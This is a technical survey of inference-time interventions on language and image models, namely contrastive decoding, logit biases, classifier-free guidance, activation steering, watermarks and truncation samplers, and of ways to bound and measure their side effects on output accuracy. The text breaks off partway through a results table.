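# Limiting the side effects of inference-time interventions on model outputs

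## Interventions on a running model and what counts as a side effect

An inference-time intervention changes what a trained neural network produces while the network runs, without changing its weights. Developers use such interventions to make language models more truthful, to hold a chatbot to a topic or tone, and to make image generators follow prompts more closely. The interventions require no retraining, and changing a single number usually strengthens, weakens or turns off their effect. They also affect outputs that needed no correction. For example, an intervention that stops a model from describing a dog that isn't in a photograph also acts on photographs that do contain dogs, and makes some correct answers wrong. Several methods limit these side effects, all of them acting somewhere between the model's internal state and the word it outputs.

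### From internal state to chosen word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture. For each token, a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens' streams, and a feedforward part, which works on one token alone. Both parts add their results to the stream (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025).

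After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the total:

probability of token i = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j

Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These four probabilities are the base distribution, meaning the distribution without any intervention.

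A decoding rule then picks a token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it prints "all" every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up in 44% of runs and "that" in 8%. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampled text has a different problem, because a real vocabulary has thousands of odd tokens that are each very improbable but together come up often enough to produce strange sentences. A temperature setting moves between the two, since dividing every logit by a number below one makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn.

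An intervention's side effects depend on the decoding method. Under greedy decoding, an intervention that leaves the top token on top doesn't change which token is chosen at that step, even if it reorders all the others. If tokens are sampled instead, every shift in probability changes some fraction of outputs.

### Four families and their formulas

**Contrastive decoding** makes two predictions for the same next token and uses the difference between them. One prediction is the expert and the other, from a weaker model or a corrupted input, is the amateur:

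new logit = (1 + α) · expert − α · amateur

The strength α sets the weight of the contrast, and a value of zero turns it off. The formula can be rearranged as the expert's logit plus α times the difference between the expert's logit and the amateur's, so a token's score rises when the expert favours it more than the amateur does and stays the same when the two agree. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) explains the coefficient 1 + α as a way to keep the strength of the contrast separate from the overall scale of the logits.

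Suppose an amateur gives "all" a logit of 1.4 and "the" 0.6, and gives the other two words the same logits as the expert. With α = 1, "all" falls to 1.0 and "the" rises to 1.2. Their probabilities become 0.35 and 0.43, so greedy decoding now picks "the".

The amateur can be the same model as the expert, with its prediction deliberately made worse. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines three methods that do this in models that take images. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the image. In practice, all three are used with a plausibility constraint, which discards tokens to which the expert assigns very low probability.

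**Logit editing** skips the second prediction and changes the scores directly:

new logit = base logit + bias

A positive bias makes a token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. A mask is a bias of minus infinity, which makes the token's probability exactly zero. As a control in their experiments, Bendre and colleagues added the same constant to the margin between "Yes" and "No" on all 9,000 questions of a test about objects in images. This is about the simplest edit possible, and the constant carries no information about any of the images.

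**Classifier-free guidance** comes from image generation, where a diffusion model starts from noise and refines it over many steps. At each step the model predicts once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler combines the two:

guided prediction = unconditional + w · (conditional − unconditional)

The survey *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the guidance weight w used in classifier-free guidance. A weight of 0 ignores the prompt, 1 gives the ordinary conditional prediction, and anything above 1 increases the prompt's influence further. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applies the method to the logits of language models, where dropping the prompt gives the unconditional prediction without extra training.

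This is contrastive decoding under another name. Put w = 1 + α into the guidance formula and multiply out:

unconditional + (1 + α) · conditional − (1 + α) · unconditional = (1 + α) · conditional − α · unconditional

The conditional prediction is the expert and the unconditional prediction is the amateur. A guidance weight of 1.5 is therefore a contrast strength of 0.5, and no intervention means a guidance weight of 1 or a contrast strength of 0. Papers use different conventions, so reported strengths are easy to misread. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) uses a scale on which 1 means ordinary prediction. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a multiple of the difference to the conditional logits, so a value of 1 in that paper corresponds to a guidance weight of 2.

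The two methods use the same algebra but may apply it to different quantities. *Cola2* (2026) applies the guidance formula to both the continuous predictions of a latent generator and the token logits of a text decoder in one system. It also warns that the probabilistic interpretation of a single guided step does not necessarily hold for the complete output.

**Activation steering** acts earlier, inside the network:

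new activation = h + α · v

Here h is the residual stream at some layer and v is a fixed vector. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a typical method. Its v is the average activation on one group of prompts minus the average on the rest, scaled to unit length, and the experiment adds α · v to h at layer 40 at every token position. Decoding is greedy so that sampling noise isn't mistaken for an effect, and a run with α = 0 detects any drift caused by the serving software.

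Steering is harder to predict than the other three because the added vector passes through all the remaining layers before it reaches the logits. The same vector can have opposite effects on different questions. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a vector built to favour correct answers helped whichever answer the model already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong.

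### Distance, fluency and correctness

A side effect is any change to a model's outputs or abilities other than the one the intervention was meant to make. What counts therefore depends on the aim, so more formal wording can be the goal of one intervention and a side effect of another. Improvements can be side effects too, although only the harmful changes are worth limiting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sort the side effects of steering into language quality, task capabilities, and safety and reliability. They score each against the unsteered model on the same prompts. This seems the right baseline, because a steered model that does badly at mathematics may have done badly before steering.

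Discussions of damage often run together three different things: how far the output distribution has moved, whether the text still reads well, and whether right answers are still right. Two invented cases pull them apart, with distance given as KL divergence. For a base distribution p and a changed distribution q,

KL = sum over tokens of p · log(p / q)

in nats when the logarithm is natural.

The distance between a model's next-token distributions before and after an intervention doesn't show whether its answer is still correct. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France puts 0.90 on "The", which would begin "The capital is Paris", and 0.05 on "Paris". Swapping the two probabilities gives a large distance, about 2.5 nats, but only makes the reply shorter. Suppose instead that the model is producing the last digit of a sum, with 0.51 on the correct "7" and 0.49 on "8". Swapping these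 gives a distance of 0.0008 nats, about three thousand times smaller, but under greedy decoding the model now gives a fluent wrong answer.

### What the usual measures leave out

KL divergence needs no answer key, but *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that it is asymmetric and unbounded and does not show which way the probabilities moved. Work on compression shows how badly this can mislead. Compression shrinks a model permanently, but it raises the same problem of comparing a changed model with its original. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) matched two compressed versions of one model at a divergence of 0.10 nats on grade-school mathematics, with nearly the same share of changed tokens. One had lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other had gained 4.8. Distance is also difficult to carry over from compression to interventions, because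 a compressed model should ideally stay at distance zero, where an intervention would have done nothing.

Felicio also measured distance along fixed text, which leaves out how a changed word affects everything after it. That effect can be large. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, had an image-captioning model continue either a neutral opening or one with extra descriptive words but no extra objects. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object was 20.00% with the neutral opening and 31.67% with the descriptive one.

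Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the tokens of some reference text. Lower is better, and a sharp rise is a fair sign of general damage. But because perplexity depends on an average, a fall in one token's probability can be offset by a rise in another's. Two tokens at probability 0.5 each give a perplexity of 2, and so do one token at 0.25 and another at 1. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, make the general point that symmetric noise in the log-probabilities leaves perplexity unchanged while the generated text gets worse.

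Having a judge rate fluency comes closer to measuring what a reader would notice. Yang and colleagues have a language model grade the fluency of each reply as 0, 1 or 2. A fluent reply can still miss the question, so they grade relevance to the instruction separately. On English prompts, one learned steering method lowered a small Gemma model's fluency score by only 0.07 points but its relevance score by 0.48.

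Benchmark accuracy measures right answers only on the questions in the benchmark, and it can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes. When Chen and colleagues ran VCD on yes-or-no questions about objects in images, overall accuracy went from 83.12% to 83.14%. However, accuracy rose from 74.36% to 76.64% on questions whose answer is "Yes" and fell from 91.89% to 89.64% on those whose answer is "No". The main effect was that the model said yes more often. The choice of summary score also matters. In *Before the Flip* (2026), raising VCD's strength from 0 to 1 cut accuracy from 85.92% to 83.19% but lowered F1, a score that balances missed objects against false alarms, by only 0.32 points.

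### Counting answers lost and answers gained

The remedy is to pair the two runs question by question. Take an invented test of 1,000 questions:

| | Right with the intervention | Wrong with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Wrong without it | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 70% before and after the intervention, but 70 answers changed from correct to wrong and 70 others changed from wrong to correct. The model is now worse for a user who relied on one of the answers that became wrong.

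Changes to individual answers often cancel out in overall accuracy. Dutta and colleagues compared six ways of storing a model's weights in fewer bits and found accuracy within 2 percentage points of the original on seven tasks, even though up to 13.6% of answers had changed between right and wrong. They attribute this to models being less confident in their wrong answers, which makes those answers more likely to change. In one 70-billion-parameter model, 4-bit storage changed 5.0% of the right answers on a broad knowledge test and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Only some of the changed wrong answers became correct, so the model gained roughly as many right answers as it lost.

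Paired counts also distinguish interventions with similar final accuracy. On 2,000 image questions, Chen and colleagues found that SID corrected 288 answers and spoiled 81, while AvisC corrected 255 and spoiled 15. SID spoiled more than five times as many correct answers as AvisC, but their final accuracies were close, at 81.5% and 83.1%. A third method, VCD, corrected 62 and spoiled 100.

When an intervention changes only a few answers, the difference between improvements and harms may be due to chance. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) steered a tiny model on 256 arithmetic puzzles. One setting improved 5 answers and worsened 4, and another improved 3 and worsened 7. The second result is still weak evidence of harm, because ten fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time.

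Results often come as rates, and then the starting accuracy matters a great deal. If a is the accuracy without the intervention,

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · share of wrong answers fixed − a · share of right answers broken

Khalooei and Sabokrou (2026), in *Does Location Matter?*, applied contrastive decoding to models that answer questions about sound recordings, and scored the cases where a model said it heard something. One model was right 57.1% of the time. The best single contrast fixed 40.7% of its errors and broke 11.1% of its correct claims, for a net gain of 11.1 points. A second model was right 93.0% of the time, and a different contrast fixed 4 of its errors (about 5%) and broke 45 of its correct claims (about 4%). The rates were similar, but the model lost 3.4 points because it had thirteen times as many correct claims as errors.

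Some experiments therefore set a minimum retention rate, the share of originally right answers that stay right. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports this rate alongside the share of errors corrected. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) requires at least 97% retention when it contrasts a model's final predictions with those of its earlier layers. This requirement works like a simple capability budget, which caps benchmark losses. On a test set of 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers, the best setting that met the requirement gained a net 2 to 4 answers. An even split overstates the benefit of intervening on a model that is usually right. If a model is 93% accurate, 97% retention lowers accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, so the intervention would have to fix about 40% of the model's original errors to break even.

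## How far a bounded change to the logits can move the output

Contrastive decoding, logit editing and guidance in language models all add a number to each token's logit before the softmax. Activation steering also changes the logits, but a developer can't tell the size of the change from the steering vector. Call the number added to a token its bias b, and let R be the difference between the largest and smallest bias in the vocabulary. R alone limits how far the next-token distribution can move, regardless of the model or the purpose of the bias. However, this limit constrains the model's answer much less than it constrains the token probabilities.

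### The limit for one token

With a bias in place, the softmax gives

new probability of token i = base probability of i · exp(b_i) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(b) over the vocabulary, weighted by base probability. An average lies between the smallest and largest values that go into it, so exp(b_i) / Z lies between e^−R and e^R. With R = 1, a token becomes at most 2.72 times as likely as before and keeps at least 37% of its old probability.

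The KL divergence follows from the same formula. Taking logarithms and averaging over the base distribution gives

KL = ln Z − average bias under the base distribution

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, caps the right-hand side at R²/8. Chlon and Huang (2026) apply it to changes in logits in *When Thoughts Become Memory*. The 8 comes from considering how the KL divergence grows as the bias increases from zero to full size. The divergence starts at zero with zero slope, and its second derivative at each point is the variance of the bias. A quantity that stays within an interval of length R has a variance of at most R²/4, reached when half the probability sits at each end. Integrating twice gives half of that, or R²/8. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) uses the same expansion for decoders with several adjustable parameters, and caps the divergence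 at a constant times the squared distance between two settings.

The cap also holds with the two distributions swapped, because subtracting the bias is a change with the same R. No log-probability moves by more than R, so the KL divergence can't exceed R. This second cap is the tighter of the two when R is greater than 8.

The output can change even when these numbers are small. In the earlier "So long and thanks for" example, the contrast lowered the logit of "all" by 0.2 and raised that of "the" by 0.3, so R was 0.5 and the cap is 0.031 nats. The actual divergence was 0.024 nats, which was enough to change the greedy choice.

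### Adding up over a whole answer

The KL divergence between two distributions over complete texts equals the sum of the expected next-token divergences. Over T tokens, the total is therefore at most T · R²/8. For R = 1 and an answer of 500 tokens, this bound is 62.5 nats.

That is a large divergence by the standards of this field. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned score to guide a frozen model towards high-reward responses. It focuses on divergences below 10 nats per response because models show clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that point. To guarantee a total under 10 nats over 500 tokens, R would have to be at most 0.4.

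The actual total is usually well below the cap, since the worst case requires the next token to be uncertain at every step. If the top token has a probability of 0.99, a bias with R = 1 can add at most 0.007 nats, about an eighteenth of the 0.125 that the formula allows. Steps without an intervention add nothing. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) sums per-step bounds in this way for text that switches between two models. The first model generates each token where the two models' predictions differ by less than a threshold, and the second model generates the rest. The result differs from the second model's own text by at most the threshold times the expected number of tokens that the first model generated.

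### When the top token loses its place

Suppose the top token leads a rival by some number of logits, and each unit of strength α raises the rival by more than it raises the top token. The top token keeps its place, and greedy decoding still picks it, as long as

α · (rival's gain − top token's gain) < original lead

Chen and colleagues use this rule to explain how contrastive decoding both corrects and spoils answers. In the example above, "all" leads "the" by 0.3 logits, and "the" gains 0.5 logits on "all" per unit of strength, so the greedy choice changes to "the" at a strength of 0.6.

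A lead in logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. If a model gives one answer probability 0.6 and another 0.4, the lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, so no bias with R below 0.405 can change the greedy answer. A bias with R = 1, applied entirely to the second answer, changes the probabilities to 0.36 and 0.64. The divergence is then 0.123 nats, close to the bound of 0.125. A much smaller divergence is enough to change the greedy answer, since the two answers tie at 0.020 nats and any further push toward the second answer changes the output.

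To stay on top under every bias with R = 1, a token must be at least 2.72 times as probable as its nearest rival. Contrasts used in practice can shift the logits much further. When self-introspective decoding changed correct answers to wrong ones in Chen and colleagues' test, the average shift towards the wrong answer was 2.28 logits, enough to displace a token nearly ten times as probable as its rival.

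### The cost of removing tokens

Truncation removes some tokens from the choice and rescales the others so that they again sum to one. If the kept tokens had a total probability of m, each one becomes 1/m times as likely. The log-ratio of new to old probability is then −ln m for every kept token, and so is its average:

KL (new from base) = sum over kept tokens of (p/m) · ln((p/m) / p) = −ln m

This average runs over the new distribution. The divergence in the other direction is infinite, because the base distribution gives some probability to tokens that now have none. R is also infinite, so the cap of R²/8 gives no useful bound.

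Keeping only tokens that hold 95% of the probability and renormalizing gives a divergence from the base of 0.051 nats per token, or about 26 nats if it happens at each of 500 steps. Keeping 88% gives about the same divergence as the worst possible bias with R = 1. No other distribution over the same kept tokens is closer to the base than the renormalized one. Chlon and Huang give the smallest divergence needed to raise an event's probability from m to t, and as t approaches 1 their formula becomes −ln m.

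How far truncation moves the output distribution has little to do with its effect on greedy decoding. In the running example, keeping only "all" and "the" moves the distribution by 0.26 nats, over ten times as much as the contrast did. But "all" is still the most likely token, because truncation doesn't reorder the tokens it keeps.

When a decoder truncates first and then adds a bias, the total KL divergence from the original distribution is at most −ln m + R²/8, where R is measured over the kept tokens only. This restriction on R helps in contrastive decoding, where the expert and the amateur can assign very different log-probabilities to tokens that have almost no chance of being right. Once truncation has removed those tokens, their biases no longer count towards R.

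### A random bias on part of the vocabulary

A text watermark is a good test case because its bias is unrelated to what is true. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) hide a statistical signal in generated text so that software can later recognise it. Before generating each token, they use the previous token to seed a random number generator, which puts a fraction γ of the vocabulary on a "green" list and the rest on a "red" list. They then add a constant δ to every green logit, so R equals δ.

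A harder version of the watermark bans red tokens altogether. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but the ban may rule it out. If "Obama" has a probability of 0.99, banning it leaves at most 0.01 for the green tokens, so the new distribution has a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats from the original. With the softer version at δ = 2, "Obama" would still have a probability of 0.93 even if it were red and every other token were green.

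Their bound on text quality compares two averages of −ln p, where p is a token's probability under the base model. Averaged over the tokens that the watermarked model draws, this is the cross-entropy. Averaged over the base model's own tokens, it is the entropy. Across random choices of the lists,

expected cross-entropy ≤ (1 + (e^δ − 1) · γ) · entropy

The proof starts from the fact that Z is at least 1, since the watermark only adds to logits. A green token's probability therefore grows by a factor of at most e^δ, and a red token's doesn't grow. Any given token is green with probability γ, so its expected new probability is at most (γ · e^δ + 1 − γ) times the old one, which is the factor in the bound. Multiplying by −ln p and summing over tokens gives the bound. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call both sides perplexity, but the formula is for the logarithm of perplexity, and their printed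 version lacks the minus sign.

With δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green, the factor is 4.19, so a base entropy of 1 nat (a perplexity of 2.7) could become a perplexity of about 66. This limit is very loose, but it shrinks to zero as the base entropy does, whereas R²/8 stays at 0.5 nats per token. It therefore explains why a watermark has little effect on tokens to which the model gives a probability close to 1.

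Kirchenbauer and colleagues also measured the effect on factual accuracy, using 50,000 trivia questions and greedy decoding at the same settings. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 37.4% to 33.6% for one model and from 29.6% to 25.9% for another. They describe this as close to a worst case, since the answers are short and must match exactly. The margin rule explains the losses, because the top token loses a lead of less than 2 logits whenever it is red and its rival is green, which happens with about a quarter of the random lists.

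### Maximising reward minus a KL penalty

So far the bias has been given, and the question was how much it costs. Mudgal and colleagues start from the other end and look for the distribution that best trades reward against divergence. At each token, they maximise

λ · (expected value of the next token) − KL (new from base)

The value V of a token is the average reward the response would receive if the base model wrote the rest of it. A separately trained scorer estimates V. The number λ sets how much divergence from the base distribution a unit of value offsets, so at λ = 0 the best choice is the base distribution.

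The solution comes from rewriting the objective. Let q be the distribution proportional to p · exp(λV), and let Z be the sum that normalises it. Then the objective equals

ln Z − KL (new from q)

The first term doesn't depend on the new distribution, and the second reaches its minimum of zero only when the new distribution is q. The best policy is therefore q, which adds λV to each logit. No other distribution gets a higher expected value at the same divergence. Contrastive decoding has the same form, with the expert's logit minus the amateur's as V and α as λ.

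The penalty alone doesn't guarantee a small divergence, because R is now λ times the range of V. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) bounds the total divergence for controlled decoding and a related method when all values lie between 0 and some number B. In that case, the formula above gives a total of at most T · (λB)²/8. Mudgal and colleagues give the log-probability that a response is safe as one example of a reward. This has no lower limit, so R has no upper limit unless the developer clips the scores.

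The bound also depends on whether the penalty applies to each token or to the whole response. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) starts from a whole-response penalty. The best distribution is then found by multiplying each complete response's probability by exp(reward/τ) and rescaling, where τ is the weight of the penalty. Hoeffding's lemma therefore applies once, to the whole response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and τ is 1, the bound on total divergence is 0.125 nats at any length, compared with 62.5 nats for 500 separate token biases with R = 1.

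This ideal distribution needs a different bias after every possible beginning of a response. Cohen and colleagues replace all of these with one fixed bias vector. They show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, this approximation lowers the reward by at most ε · √(T/8), where ε measures how far the fixed vector is from the ideal bias and T is the response length in tokens. Even with an ε of 0.1, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.79 over 500 tokens, so it is weak for long answers. In practice, the vector raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 30.3% to 33.1%. When the researchers rewarded short answers instead, lowering τ at first shortened the answers without hurting accuracy. Lowering it further made the model stop too early, and accuracy fell.

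Choosing among complete responses is a simpler way to keep the total KL divergence from the original model independent of length. Mudgal and colleagues use the known result that picking the best of K samples gives a divergence of at most ln K − (K − 1)/K, which is 2.9 nats for 50 samples, though the model has to generate all 50.

### Right answers, wrong answers and long answers

A KL limit also limits lost accuracy, but only weakly. By Pinsker's inequality, when the model samples its tokens, the probability of any event, including a correct answer, changes by at most √(KL/2). To guarantee a loss of no more than 5 percentage points, R must be at most 0.2 for one-token answers and at most 0.009 for 500-token answers. An R of 0.009 would leave most interventions with almost no effect.

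Chlon and Huang separate the size of a change from its direction with an exact formula for the expected change in the log-probability of the true next token:

expected change = (average bias on true tokens − average bias on the model's predictions) − KL

The part in brackets is positive if the bias points towards the truth and negative if it points away. The KL term is a penalty in either case, and R²/8 bounds only this term. For a random bias such as the watermark's, the bracket averages to zero, leaving only the penalty. At small strengths, the penalty grows with the square of the strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves the same for the loss under activation steering.

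The margin rule also applies when the model's top answer is wrong. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95 and the right one 0.05, the wrong answer leads by 2.94 logits, and no bias with a smaller R can correct it, even one that favors the right answer. A cap on R therefore helps most when wrong answers have smaller leads than right ones. Dutta and colleagues found that models are less confident in their wrong answers, which suggests that this is often the case.

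The margin rule compares two runs only while their text is identical. After the first changed token, the model continues from different words, and the original leads no longer apply. This matters most for long answers. If each token had an independent 1% chance of changing, 99% of 500-token answers would contain at least one change. Many changes would be harmless, such as a swapped synonym. But if an answer opens with "Yes" at probability 0.6 or "No" at 0.4 and then defends that choice for 500 tokens, a bias on the first token alone can reverse the greedy answer, because every later token follows from the new opening. The KL divergence needed is barely more than 0.020 nats, far below the 10-nat range in which Mudgal and colleagues work.

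## Restricting the choice to plausible tokens

Contrastive decoding can pick a token to which the expert model assigns almost no probability. The usual safeguard is truncation. Before applying the contrast, the decoder discards every token whose probability under the expert is too far below that of the expert's most likely token. This prevents the worst outputs, but the contrast can still replace a right answer with a plausible wrong one.

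### Two ways the contrast goes wrong

In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) give each candidate token the score

score = ln(expert probability) − ln(amateur probability)

The expert is a large language model, and the amateur is the smallest model in the same family. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so subtracting the amateur's log-probability from the expert's penalises these errors. In one example, greedy decoding keeps repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", while the contrast favours "1961", a correct continuation to which the expert assigns a probability of only 0.1.

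This score has no strength setting. It ranks tokens as the formula with strength α does when α approaches infinity and the expert's own logit becomes negligible compared with the contrast.

The first failure is that an implausible token can get the highest score. In the same example, the expert gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion and the amateur gives it 8 in 100 trillion. Both probabilities are tiny, but the expert's is nearly 40,000 times the amateur's, so "NetMessage" scores 10.6, far above "1961".

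The second failure is that an obvious token can score lower than bad continuations. For example, the tokenizer splits "unicorn" into two parts, and after the first part both models give the ending a probability of about 0.99, so its score is only 0.0006.

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, call the second failure "obvious blindness". They explain it by treating contrastive decoding as a way to estimate a larger model's logits. If each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size, then adding α times the difference between the expert's and amateur's logits to the expert's logit extends that line beyond the expert. With α = 1, a 70-million-parameter amateur and a 6.9-billion-parameter expert would estimate the logits of a model with about 680 billion parameters.

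Linear extrapolation fails when the true curve bends. Chang and colleagues give the example of an easy question whose clues point to bees. The amateur already gives "Bees" a high logit, so the line for "Bees" is almost flat. Only the expert gives "Invertebrates" a logit high enough to make it a possible answer, so its line is steep and ends up above the one for "Bees" when extended.

### The plausibility constraint

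Li and colleagues address both failures with one rule. A token stays in the running only if

expert probability of the token ≥ β · expert probability of the top token

β is 0.1 throughout, so a token is kept only if its probability is at least a tenth of the top token's. This means its logit can be at most −ln β, or 2.30, below the top token's. Every other token gets a score of minus infinity. The amateur model does not affect which tokens are kept.

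The rule removes "NetMessage" and keeps "1961". It also protects "unicorn". The threshold there is 0.099, and all the other tokens together have a probability of only 0.01, so "unicorn" is the only token left and the contrast can't change the choice.

The same reasoning gives a general zone in which the contrast has no effect. Let p be the top token's probability. The other tokens share 1 − p, so no single rival can have more than that, and a rival needs at least βp to survive. No rival survives if

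1 − p < βp, which means p > 1 / (1 + β)

At β = 0.1, the decoder always outputs the expert's top token if the expert gives it a probability above 90.9%, whatever the amateur predicts and however strong the contrast is. This is true of sampling as well as greedy decoding. The limit is 95.2% at β = 0.05 and 66.7% at β = 0.5.

Below the limit, whether any other token remains eligible depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.60 and the threshold is 0.06. Forty other tokens at 0.01 each would all be excluded, but a single token at 0.40 would remain eligible and might be chosen.

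### An example with four tokens

Suppose the two models give these probabilities:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Amateur | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Difference in log-probability | −0.18 | 1.10 | −0.59 | 1.39 |

Selecting by the difference alone gives token 4, the expert's least likely option. With β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.05, which removes token 4. Token 2 then has the largest difference among the remaining tokens, so it is selected instead of token 1, the expert's first choice. Only a β above 0.6 would guarantee token 1, because it would remove all the others.

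The constraint matters less for greedy decoding when the contrast strength is modest. Under the formula with strength α, token 2 overtakes token 1 at α = 0.40, but token 4 doesn't overtake token 2 until α = 7.0. At α = 1, greedy decoding therefore picks token 2 with or without the constraint. Consistent with this, *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that results are "fairly insensitive" to the threshold while the strength stays below 1. Sampling still benefits from the constraint, because without it the probability of token 4 rises from 4% to 10% at α = 1.

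Even with the constraint, the contrast can still replace a right answer with a plausible wrong one. The same paper used a threshold of 0.1 and a strength of 0.5 on two tests of factual recall, and accuracy fell from 60.0% to 57.8% on one and from 72.2% to 69.9% on the other. On grade-school mathematics, with the same threshold, a strength of 0.25 raised a 65-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 51.0% to 57.7%, but a strength of 1 lowered it to 44.6%.

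### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Truncation is also common in ordinary sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. Nguyen and colleagues note that the plausibility constraint uses the same relative threshold. Min-p, however, samples directly from the remaining tokens, with no contrast.

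The rules can keep very different numbers of tokens:

| Expert's probabilities | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Relative threshold, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.16, 0.04 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.95, then five tokens at 0.01 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.89, then eleven tokens at 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Twenty tokens at 0.05 | 3 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.10, then a hundred tokens at 0.009 | 3 | 90 | 1 |

Top-k would work poorly with a contrast. Unless k is 1, it keeps at least one token besides the top one, so the contrast could still select another token over "unicorn". Top-p does protect confident predictions, since it keeps only the top token once that token's probability reaches p. But when the top token's probability is just below p, top-p can also keep very unlikely tokens. In the third row, it keeps a token with 1/89 of the top token's probability, and a large contrast could select it.

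The relative threshold never admits such a token, but it sets no limit on how much probability it discards. In the last row it discards 90%, which moves the distribution by 2.3 nats, whereas top-p at 0.9 can never move it by more than 0.105 nats. *Self-Aug* (2025) criticises the constraint for using only the top probability. It proposes a threshold that loosens when the distribution is flat, to avoid discarding relevant tokens, and tightens when the model is confident.

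Temperature can also weaken a relative threshold. If the decoder divides the logits by a temperature τ first, a threshold of β is equivalent to a threshold of β^τ on the original probabilities. At τ = 3, for example, 0.1 becomes 0.001. Min-p applies the temperature first. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a sentence about rainbows should continue with "light", which has a probability of 98.3%, while "sunlight" has 1.3%. At τ = 3 these become 34.4% and 8.1%, and min-p keeps both. The plausibility constraint avoids this problem if the decoder applies it before the temperature, as Chen and colleagues do.

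In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions fell almost to zero under top-k, top-p and min-p at a temperature of 10. Accuracy stayed much higher under two rules that use the logits to make their cut, and so keep the same tokens at any temperature. One of these, their own rule, sorts the logits and cuts where they drop most steeply, giving more weight to drops near the top.

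It isn't clear that any of the three common rules produces better text at ordinary temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved both quality and diversity. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed their evidence. Of 12 comparisons based on the original human ratings, only one still favoured min-p after a correction for multiple tests. On grade-school mathematics, min-p did no better than the other samplers when the same number of settings was tried for each. The case for a relative threshold in contrastive decoding therefore depends on which tokens it excludes from the contrast.

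### Removing the constraint or changing the threshold

In 2022, Li and colleagues tested their method without the plausibility constraint, using a 1.5-billion-parameter expert. MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text on which higher is better, fell from 0.92 to 0.01, and perplexity rose from 17.77 to about 200,000. Lexical diversity rose from 0.89 to the maximum of 1.0, presumably because incoherent text rarely repeats words. This result is close to a worst case, because scoring tokens only by the difference between the expert's and the amateur's log-probabilities amounts to a contrast of infinite strength.

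Removing the constraint also seriously damages outputs at ordinary intervention strengths. In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) contrast two runs of the same model, one with a prompt that encourages a behaviour and one with a prompt that discourages it. They tested the constraint on questions paired with a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training. They measured the percentage of outputs that contained either the passage's answer or the model's original one, so a low score suggests irrelevant or garbled text.

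| Model | No contrast | Contrast without constraint | Contrast with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78.9 | 30.7 | 77.8 |
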